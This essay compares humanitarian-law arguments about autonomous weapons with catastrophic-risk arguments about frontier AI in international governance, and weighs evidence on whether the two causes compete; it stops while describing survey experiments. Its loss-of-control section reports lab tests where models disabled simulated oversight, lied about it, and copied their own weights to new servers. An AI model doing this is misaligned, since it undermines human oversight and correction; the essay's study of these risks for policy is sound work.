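# Humanitarian Law and Catastrophic Risk as Allied or Rival Causes in AI Governance

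## The two ways of describing AI's dangers, and how to tell allies from rivals

People who want international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) argue for them on two different grounds. Some warn that weapons able to choose their own targets will kill civilians, breach the laws of war and leave nobody accountable for the deaths. Others warn that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could help someone kill very many people or could permanently escape human control. A framing is a choice of which features of a problem to stress, and it usually implies who is at fault and what the remedy should be. The first framing, humanitarian, leads to calls for a treaty on weapons, while the second, catastrophic risk, leads to calls for tests and limits for the companies that build the largest models.

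The two groups share some members and face some of the same reluctant governments. Observers disagree about whether the groups help each other, and some critics hold that warnings of extinction distract from the people AI already harms. Judging that dispute requires knowing what each group is asking for.

### What the laws of war require of a commander

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how states and armed groups may fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation mandated to promote that law, applies it to autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors detect heat, shape or movement, and it strikes when they match a stored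 "target profile". The weapon need not contain AI. Guns that defend ships against incoming missiles can work this way, as can some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target.

The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems, meaning software that only proposes targets to a human who formally decides. But Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition of more than 270 organisations, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that militaries were already using such software in Gaza, Ukraine, Yemen and elsewhere, in some cases with immense harm.

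IHL's rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians. A tank is a military objective by its nature and generally stays one, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is one only while they are using it. So a weapon programmed to attack anything with the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one programmed to attack the model of truck soldiers are using may well hit a truck full of fleeing families. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender, whom the law protects, can look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

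The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the means that will harm civilians least, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the facts change.

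All of these are judgments about a particular attack at a given place and time. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC holds that when commanders activate such a weapon, they must assess every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. They can do that only if the weapon's scope is small. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects such as radars and warships, in places without civilians, for a limited time and under a human supervisor who can switch them off.

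Russia and the United States, among others, reply that existing law suffices, as ThePrint has reported. Their argument is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. The ICRC itself holds that existing law already severely restricts autonomous weapons and prohibits some. Some states also expect military AI to be more precise and less prone to error than people, which would protect civilians, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey of UN debates by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026). The ICRC answers that governments interpret the existing rules differently, so a new text would at least settle what the rules are.

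### Who answers for a strike that nobody chose

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys one of those trucks and kills a family. The commander chose an area and a type of target, but not this truck. A programmer wrote the target profile, perhaps years before. The weapon matched the truck to the profile, and no court can try a weapon. IHL places duties on states and individuals, while a war crimes conviction generally requires a person who intended the unlawful result or knowingly risked it. In this case there may be no such person, which advocates of new rules call the accountability gap.

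In 2019 governments agreed, through their expert group in Geneva, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. They have not agreed on what follows from that. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the same group, holds that there can be no real accountability without "meaningful human control". A government content with present law can answer that a human always decides to launch, so that human is responsible.

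The central question is whether a court could fairly convict someone for a strike they could not have foreseen. The ICRC's paper does not cover accountability, but its reading of IHL suggests a partial answer. On that reading, launching a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict amounts to firing blind, which is unlawful whatever the weapon hits. If courts adopted this reading, they could close much of the accountability gap without a treaty, but not in cases where a commander carefully predicted the weapon's effects and it did something else.

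### The Geneva talks and the veto

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which they have added protocols on particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The group's draft *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

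States disagree about whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want to include it because a definition without it might cover guided missiles. Most other states think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could leave some weapons outside the definition. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes to each state's interest in how much a future agreement would cover.

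The CCW works by consensus, so any state can veto a text. In November 2026 a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of no fixed legal status, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report sympathetic to a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote. In December 2025 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, though the resolution is not binding.

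One government can veto a humanitarian proposal in Geneva, so a proposal's failure there is not in itself evidence that concern about catastrophic risk displaced it, or that the two causes are rivals.

### Catastrophic risk: misuse and loss of control

Misuse, in which someone sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier, is the simpler of the two main routes to catastrophe. Most misuse, such as fraud and fake intimate images, is nowhere near catastrophic in scale. The fear is that AI will help people make biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks on systems that whole populations depend on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons.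 It is hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds amateurs back.

Loss of control means that people become unable to direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a nearly identical definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would have to be impossible or extremely costly. In their analysis, three conditions must occur together: the system can evade monitoring and carry out long plans, it tends to use that ability against people's intentions, and someone has deployed it where it has the access to do damage.

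The tendency could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted the training but was not the one they intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts as loss of control a slower process in which people passively cede control to AI systems that never resist them.

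Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause loss of control, but their evidence predated December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish only some coding tasks of about half an hour. Systems have become much more capable since. The Singapore document, from August 2026, cites evidence that today's systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. Two months later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found the scenarios as a whole only weakly plausible, but still recommended that governments keep watching for their components.

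The two framings rest on different kinds of evidence. Humanitarian advocates can point to weapons in service, while those who fear loss of control rely mostly on forecasts and on how AI systems behave in laboratory tests. That evidence may be right, but a sceptical diplomat can dismiss it much more easily.

### Two meanings of "control"

Both groups demand human control, but they mean different things by it. Humanitarian advocates want a person, usually a commander, to decide when a weapon strikes and against whom. Catastrophic-risk advocates want humanity to keep the ability to direct, correct and shut down advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more generally, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A loss of control at a lower level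 need not mean a loss at a higher one.

Anti-personnel mines show how much the demand for human control over force can differ from the demand for human control over advanced AI. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a person's presence or contact sets them off with no further human act. The soldier who buries a mine does not choose who will step on it, perhaps years later, so human control over force is about as weak as it can be. But mines cannot plan, learn or copy themselves, so no number of them would bring humanity closer to losing control of advanced AI.

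Catastrophic-risk advocates worry about frontier models even when they run in a data centre with no weapon attached. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. These were crude acts in artificial settings, but advocates fear the same acts from a far more capable system. IHL would not apply to them, since there would be no armed conflict and no attack. The same gap can arise inside an army. An officer might approve each strike that a frontier model proposes, and so satisfy a rule on human approval, even though the model's developers had lost the ability to correct it.

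The two concerns overlap in places. The ICRC objects to weapons with opaque machine learning because users cannot predict their effects, and the worry about loss of control stems partly from developers' inability to fully predict their models. The concerns also overlap on nuclear command, where António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision to use the weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the danger of military AI in general with the existential danger of nuclear arms. However, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that ethicists of military AI have concentrated on physical weapons and given too little weight to loss of control.

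Counting shared terms can overstate how much the humanitarian-law and catastrophic-risk groups agree. Guterres's 2025 report on military AI lists the loss of human control among its chief concerns, but the phrase there refers mainly to control over the use of force. A search for the phrase would count the report as agreeing with the catastrophic-risk group when it may not.

### Who belongs to each group

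The humanitarian group includes the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which Human Rights Watch co-founded. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ICRC's president and Guterres jointly warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines. Many in this group also care about inequality. Owuamanam (2026), a humanitarian practitioner who has worked in Nigeria, argues that autonomous weapons will do the most harm to people who can neither build nor counter them.

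The catastrophic-risk side includes the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Center for AI Safety and a number of prominent AI scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio. FLI belongs in practice to both groups, because it also campaigns on autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell does too. His book *Human Compatible* treats the control of advanced AI as a problem of aligning machines' objectives with human values, and he has spoken publicly against autonomous weapons for years. Which group someone belongs to therefore depends on what they emphasize. Either side might have written the warning in Owuamanam's essay that humanity could lose oversight of its own instruments of violence.

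### Alliance, crowding out or separation

The causes could affect each other in three ways. The first is alliance, in which the groups act together. Agreement alone is weak evidence of an alliance, because coalition members must coordinate and usually commit their names, staff or money. After the Geneva conference of November 2026, FLI's Max Tegmark and Stop Killer Robots issued separate statements condemning the result and blaming delay. That is a sign of common cause, but a joint statement, a shared treaty demand, overlapping membership or a grant from one to the other would be stronger evidence of an alliance.

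Crowding out means that one cause loses attention, money or legal text because the other gained it. This is plausible because, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes, public bodies that oversee AI must divide limited resources among several risks. A loss for one cause after a gain for the other suggests crowding out, but may have another explanation. For example, the 2026 edition of the safety report by Bengio and colleagues concentrated on frontier risks and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered but which don't concern weapons. The report attributes the change to a division of labour with a new UN scientific panel, though it could also be read as present harms giving way to speculative ones.

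Separation means that the causes advance in different forums with little effect on each other. Bruun and colleagues find "a clear separation" at the UN between military and civilian AI governance, and the new scientific panel may deal only with non-military uses. Parallel growth in such forums would be consistent with separation but would not prove it, because the same small foreign ministry may have to staff both meetings.

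The two causes may gain or lose support together because of a third factor, so a shared trend does not establish that they are allies. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. A government that had turned against international AI rules in general would abandon both causes at once, and their joint decline would not show how one affects the other. One cause can also stall while the other advances without the two being rivals. Russia's objection, for example, would have blocked a negotiating mandate in Geneva even if nobody had worried about superhuman AI.

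A cause can also lose coverage to another even while its own coverage grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 40 articles on autonomous weapons and 10 on AI catastrophe in one year, then 60 and 90 in the next. Both causes have grown, but the weapons campaign's share of the coverage has dropped from 80 to 40 per cent. Whether the campaign lost anything depends on how many articles it would have had in the second year if coverage of AI catastrophe had not grown. It gained 10 articles if that number is 50 and lost 20 if it is 80. No one can observe that number directly. Better evidence comes from cases where the link between the causes is visible, such as a funder that moves a grant from one to the other, a delegation that trades away a clause, or an experiment that shows only some people a warning of extinction.

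## Arguments that the two causes compete and arguments that they help each other

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies attacked the letter because they thought it focused on speculative dangers and ignored harm the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this as a quarrel between two loosely defined communities. AI ethics researchers mainly study present social harms, such as biased decisions and the mistreatment of workers. AI safety researchers are better known for studying whether advanced systems could escape control.

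Most of the published argument about whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other causes concerns harms such as biased algorithms and leaves out the laws of war. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) lists autonomous weapons with data privacy and biased algorithms among the issues usually called "near-term". But a disarmament lawyer in Geneva and a researcher of biased hiring software work in different forums and face different opponents, so a finding about one field may not hold for the other.

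### The distraction argument

The argument that the two causes compete has three premises: attention and money for AI's dangers are limited, discussion of extinction takes up a share of them, and that share would otherwise go to harms that are happening now. If all three are true, the victims of present harms lose some attention or money when extinction is in the news.

The academic paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) tests the argument in detail, after reconstructing it from interviews, blogs and editorials. It cites Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and lost privacy. Someone on the humanitarian side has therefore made the complaint, although Kaltheuner's examples did not include weapons. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at FLI, which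 is a party to the dispute.

The premise that resources are limited holds best within a single budget or timetable. The expert group in Geneva meets for a set number of days a year, so time spent on one clause is unavailable for others. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and money overall are not always zero-sum. They suggest that someone who considers how AI might end humanity has to think about many routes to disaster, and may come to take other risks more seriously too. They accept that some choices are exclusive. For example, a person worried about present harms might want effort spent on removing biased and toxic material from training data, which a person worried about extinction might consider useless.

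Critics hold that technology executives steer debate towards distant dangers so that nobody regulates what they sell today. Swoboda and colleagues look at companies and legislators to see whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and find little evidence that it does so consistently. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google withdrew the feature. That year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

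These examples show that present harms kept some attention, but not that they kept as much as they would have had otherwise. Newsom's veto is the most useful example because both causes came before him in the same year and he vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill. One of his stated reasons was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. A complaint about neglected risks therefore helped to defeat the bill, though Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models in 2025.

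The weakest premise concerns where the share would otherwise have gone. Swoboda and colleagues point out that searches for AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread, but both might have grown faster without the competition. Baum (2018) raises a better objection in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that many people who worry about transformative AI came to it through an ethical concern for the very long term, looking for whatever might affect it most, so for them AI competes with nuclear war and global warming. If such a donor lost interest in AI, the money would probably go to preventing pandemics or nuclear war, with little going to a campaign against autonomous weapons.

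The distraction argument is more plausible for news coverage and legislative time than for philanthropic money. An editor who wants one story about AI in a given week, for example, may well choose between autonomous weapons and extinction.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* also argued that doomsday talk presents AI as immensely powerful, which encourages nations to race for it and raises the risk of conflict fought with AI-powered weapons. If so, talk of extinction would harm the humanitarian cause even if the two causes didn't compete for attention. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains both the boom and the fear. That is the simpler explanation for private investment, but it does less to explain military spending, which they do not examine.

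They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that there could be some distraction. Conversely, Bristow and colleagues report that people worried about uncontrollable AI sometimes compare work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

### A rate of crowding out

"Some distraction" could mean a great deal or almost nothing, so it helps to put the idea as a ratio:

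crowding-out rate = what one cause loses because of the other's gain ÷ the other's gain

Suppose funding for work on AI catastrophe rises by 100 units and, as a result, the campaign against autonomous weapons receives 20 units less than it otherwise would have. The rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, and the other 80 units came from elsewhere, perhaps new donors. The rate would be zero if the weapons campaign's funding were unaffected, and 1 if all 100 units came out of that campaign. If donors drawn in by fear of catastrophe gave the weapons campaign 10 extra units, the rate would be −0.1, meaning that the causes were helping each other.

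Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these values. Evidence that the rate is below 1 does not show that it is zero. The rate may also vary by resource, and could be near zero for money but substantial for newspaper coverage. Survey experiments can test whether warnings of extinction change what individual readers worry about, but they cannot measure how a ministry divides its staff.

### A divided research community

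If the two causes are separate, their members should have little contact. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such a gap between safety and ethics researchers. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that concerned either field, and sorted papers and authors by the keywords they used. They then mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors of the same type, significantly more than chance would produce.

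Roytburg and Miller's own counts suggest a less sharp split, since 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. They also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence has little to do with the divide.

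The study measures how separate the groups are, but separate groups can still compete for the same grants. It also covers computer-science conferences, where few treaty negotiators publish. AI safety research is more likely to overlap with humanitarian law on technical problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that much of the work concerns faults in present systems. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can cause a system to misclassify what it sees. A weapon that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one has this kind of fault. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that presenting AI safety only as a way to prevent extinction will put off people who doubt that risk but would support the safety measures.

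### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

FLI's November 2020 essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* argues that the two causes help each other. It was written for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has strongly influenced AI safety research. The essay starts from the impression that parts of this movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons. So some of the people most worried about AI catastrophe did not see the weapons campaign as their own cause at the time.

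The main argument is that controlling autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run, and precedent" for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Both involve rivals who fear falling behind, governments that keep secrets, and machines whose behaviour people cannot fully predict. The danger from both technologies comes first from their incompetence and later from their competence. Controlling either would probably take an agreement among hostile military powers. Civilian bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier, so they give no practice in this hardest part. Autonomous weapons were unpopular with the public and had few corporate defenders in 2020, and the essay calls controlling them the easiest available chance of a "win" in coordination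 among military powers.

The essay also argues that the weapons could be catastrophic in themselves. Its example is a swarm of tiny armed drones costing $100 each. Doubling that to cover delivery, and again because half the drones fail, gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. One person could order such an attack without an army, which is the essay's test for a weapon of mass destruction. A reader objected that drones at that price fly only about 100 metres, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that nobody seemed to be building such swarms three years after FLI's film *Slaughterbots* depicted them. The author replied that the reader had assumed little progress in attack capabilities, and pointed to armed drones already made in Turkey.

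Their sharpest exchange concerned war between great powers. The essay uses estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war in the next few decades, and 1 to 7 billion deaths if it happens. Raising that chance by a tenth would cause between 500,000 and about 150 million more deaths on average. The reader answered that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and that cutting this toll by a quarter through automation would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. The reader also suggested middle values for nuclear war of 10 per cent and 4 billion deaths. These give an expected toll of 400 million, so raising the chance of war from 10 to 10.02 per cent would outweigh the lives saved. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war any likelier. The essay's author thought they would, because machines would react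 to each other too fast for people to intervene. The reader thought that clashes in which fewer soldiers die would be less likely to escalate.

The same reader also objected to the idea of a rehearsal, arguing that a ban would sacrifice the chance to practise building such systems responsibly. The author replied that the practice worth having was in adversaries deciding together what people may delegate to machines. The reader also asked what the 1997 Ottawa treaty against landmines had taught anyone about coordinating on AGI. The author preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a comparison. That treaty helped to stigmatise a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. A treaty on frontier AI would need inspections.

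Another reader thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first AGI would come from science or commerce, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. The author conceded that the weapons work would then matter less. The same reader feared that a badly drafted weapons treaty would use up states' and companies' goodwill towards any AI regulation. This reverses the distraction argument, since the humanitarian cause would be taking support away from the catastrophic-risk one. The author doubted that goodwill is in fixed supply and expected each agreement to make the next one easier.

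Events since 2020, most recently Russia's blocking of a negotiating mandate in Geneva, have made an easy win on autonomous weapons look less likely. If autonomous weapons were the easiest case, the prospects for a treaty on AGI look worse than the essay supposed, and failure on autonomous weapons may even lead governments to conclude that they can refuse a treaty with few consequences. Still, some diplomats have gained practice in defining autonomy and human control during years of talks, and they could use it elsewhere.

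### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

The essay argues that catastrophic-risk advocates should adopt a humanitarian cause for their own reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, generalises the idea. It borrows from legal theory the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule while still disagreeing about why it is right, and gives the regulation of military AI as one example. A lawyer could support a ban on weapons that target people because such weapons breach the rule of distinction, and FLI could support it because swarms might kill hundreds of thousands of people.

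Baum proposes three kinds of work that could serve both sides. Campaigners could encourage AI researchers to care about how their work affects society, a habit that might last as the technology advances. Engineers could study faults that occur in weak and powerful systems alike. Governments could hire people who understand AI and build institutions that will still exist when more advanced systems arrive. Baum cites legal scholarship on who is responsible for an autonomous weapon as one example of expertise that carries over. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that policies and collaborations begun now could affect long-term outcomes. In return, people concerned with present harms could use forecasting by those concerned with catastrophic risk.

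Prunkl and Whittlestone think that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide possible partnerships. They separate how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are, since these can vary independently. An autonomous weapon can use simple, existing technology, yet its use can set a lasting custom about who may decide to kill. A swarm built from similar parts could do extreme damage. Someone who cares most about certainty and someone who cares most about scale could both have reason to work on governing such weapons.

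These proposals come mostly from scholars at institutes that study catastrophic risk or the long-term future of AI. Baum wrote from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Prunkl was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The proposals are therefore weak evidence that humanitarian lawyers want an alliance. Such agreements may also break down when the parties have to interpret the text. A clause on "human control" could attract both groups and later divide them, since they mean different things by the phrase. General wording makes a text easier to agree on but also harder to enforce. Baum mentions a proposal that policy should tell people to choose whichever AI design is "more beneficial to society", so that the rule does not go out of date. That rule is too vague for a commander to apply to a target or for a court to convict anyone under it.

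The two groups might ally against a common opponent even where they lack common reasons. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from an institute that fears extinction, one from an institute that studies AI's harm to marginalised people, and one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who treats regulation as an obstacle to human progress. Unlike Andreessen, both institutes want people to be able to refuse some technology. The paper itself emphasizes the danger that each story narrows the policies people will consider. Because it examines only one text per camp, it can show what the stories contain but not how they affect governments.

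### What scholars of campaigns expect

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, looks at individual organisations, whereas the arguments so far treat a cause's supporters as if they all decided together. Her book *"Lost" Causes*, which she introduces in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, examines why some issues attract global attention and others do not, with killer robots as one of its cases. Part of her answer is that a few leading organisations act as gatekeepers, chiefly Human Rights Watch and the ICRC in humanitarian disarmament. International rule-making followed when they took up small arms, but no comparable process began for depleted uranium ammunition, which they largely passed over. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a full report on autonomous weapons, committing staff and its reputation to the subject and separating it from the existing dispute about remotely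 piloted drones.

If Carpenter is right, any crowding out would happen inside those organisations, which have limited staff and could in principle drop autonomous weapons for something newer. Kaltheuner's comments suggest that in 2023 at least one senior person at Human Rights Watch was inclined to keep extinction off the agenda. If the whole organisation took that view, catastrophic-risk advocates were more likely to build their own separate network than to displace autonomous weapons there. However, staff who move between organisations may bring their issues with them, so a few job changes could alter this.

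Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer offer a reason for slow progress on autonomous weapons that is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Their article compares the campaign against these weapons with earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. A landmine is an object that a treaty can name and states can destroy, but autonomy is a function that a programmer can add to many kinds of weapon. Rosert and Sauer therefore think that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require human control over the critical steps in targeting. IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Rosert works, summarises the article in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*.

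The landmine campaign also relied on the argument that mines cannot tell a soldier from a child. Rosert and Sauer's earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, points out that reusing this argument would make autonomous weapons acceptable once they can distinguish civilians. Rosert and Sauer prefer to base the case on human dignity, which a machine violates by deciding to kill a person, however accurately it aims. This would bring humanitarian advocates closer to FLI in one respect, because neither the dignity argument nor FLI's weakens as AI improves. But a state that expects better sensors to spare civilians will find the dignity argument harder to accept, since it might forbid a weapon that saved lives.

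The choice of forum matters as well. Opponents of landmines left the CCW after one failed attempt in 1996, opponents of cluster munitions did the same a decade later, and both groups won treaties outside it. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* says that opponents of killer robots stayed for two conference cycles over ten years, and attributes part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, considers a binding rule on human control difficult to reach within the CCW but still feasible. He belongs to a group that co-founded the campaign, which may make him more hopeful than most.

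### The nuclear comparison

Humanitarian arguments and arguments about catastrophic risk can concern the same danger, as they do with nuclear weapons. For decades governments discussed these weapons mainly in terms of deterrence and strategic stability. In 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty expressed concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use. Governments then held three conferences, in 2013 and 2014, on what a detonation would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, called this a humanitarian reframing and argued that it opened the way to a ban even without the nuclear-armed states. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

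The comparison holds in two respects. Talk of mass catastrophe did not stop a humanitarian campaign from growing, and the campaign used the catastrophe as its main evidence. States without the bomb also gained a role, because it could harm them too. A state with no frontier AI company could claim a role on the same grounds, since it could be harmed if control of frontier AI were lost.

Other features of the nuclear case do not carry over to AI. Nuclear weapons cause both the civilian suffering and the danger to civilisation, so a ban on them addresses both concerns. In AI, the drone that hits a truck and the model that evades its developers are usually different systems, and a treaty on one may leave the other untouched. Victims from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the test sites can also testify about nuclear weapons, and humanitarian campaigners draw much of their authority from such people. In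 *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in hard times from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, Hine-Wai Loose of the campaign Control Arms speaks of a duty to people "caught up in the worst of situations". Loss of control over advanced AI has no survivors who can testify. FLI's essay also reverses the nuclear campaign's approach by presenting a humanitarian problem as a possible catastrophe.

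The nuclear treaty has also had limited success, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters say it stigmatises the weapons and may change behaviour over time, as the landmine treaty did among some states outside it. But stigma works slowly, and a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies build the most capable models. NATO governments have objected that the nuclear ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban, too, has been accused of harming another good cause.

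### What each theory predicts

These theories differ in what they would lead one to find in budgets, negotiating texts, campaign statements and meeting records.

| Theory | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | A funder, ministry or delegation moves money, staff or treaty text from weapons to catastrophic risk and gives that as its reason | Work on weapons grows as fast as before, or faster, in the places where talk of catastrophe is most common |
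| Rehearsal | Negotiators, definitions or clauses from the weapons talks reappear in agreements on frontier AI | Agreements on frontier AI exclude military uses and borrow nothing from the weapons talks |
| Agreement without shared reasons | Both groups ask for the same clause and justify it differently | They ask for different clauses, or fall out over what a shared clause means |
| Gatekeepers | Other humanitarian groups take up catastrophic risk only after Human Rights Watch or the ICRC does | Smaller groups put it on the humanitarian agenda without them |
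| Poor fit with the landmine model | States stall over definitions and consensus, including in years with little talk of catastrophe | They stall only after such talk spreads |
| Humanitarian reframing | States without frontier AI describe loss of control in terms of its victims and seek a treaty by majority vote | They leave the subject to the leading AI powers and technical bodies |

The distraction argument and the landmine explanation both predict a stalled weapons treaty, but the date of the stall can help distinguish them. The expert group in Geneva began work in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT and the pause letter publicized warnings of extinction. If the same governments raised the same objections before and after 2023, the warnings probably did not cause the deadlock. They might still have reduced the campaign's press coverage or donations, which the Geneva records would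 not show.

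## Experiments and attention data on whether extinction warnings distract

Survey experiments can test the distraction argument well on individual readers, because researchers randomly assign who sees an extinction warning. The evidence on editors, voters and foundations comes from search records, grants and opinion polls, which many other events also affect.

### Experiments on readers of AI news

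Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments conducted from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

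The experiments had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing style.

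Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be, so Study 2 asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures. A reader who has just read about extinction might think biased hiring software is as likely as before but less important, and only the impact ratings would show that kind of distraction.

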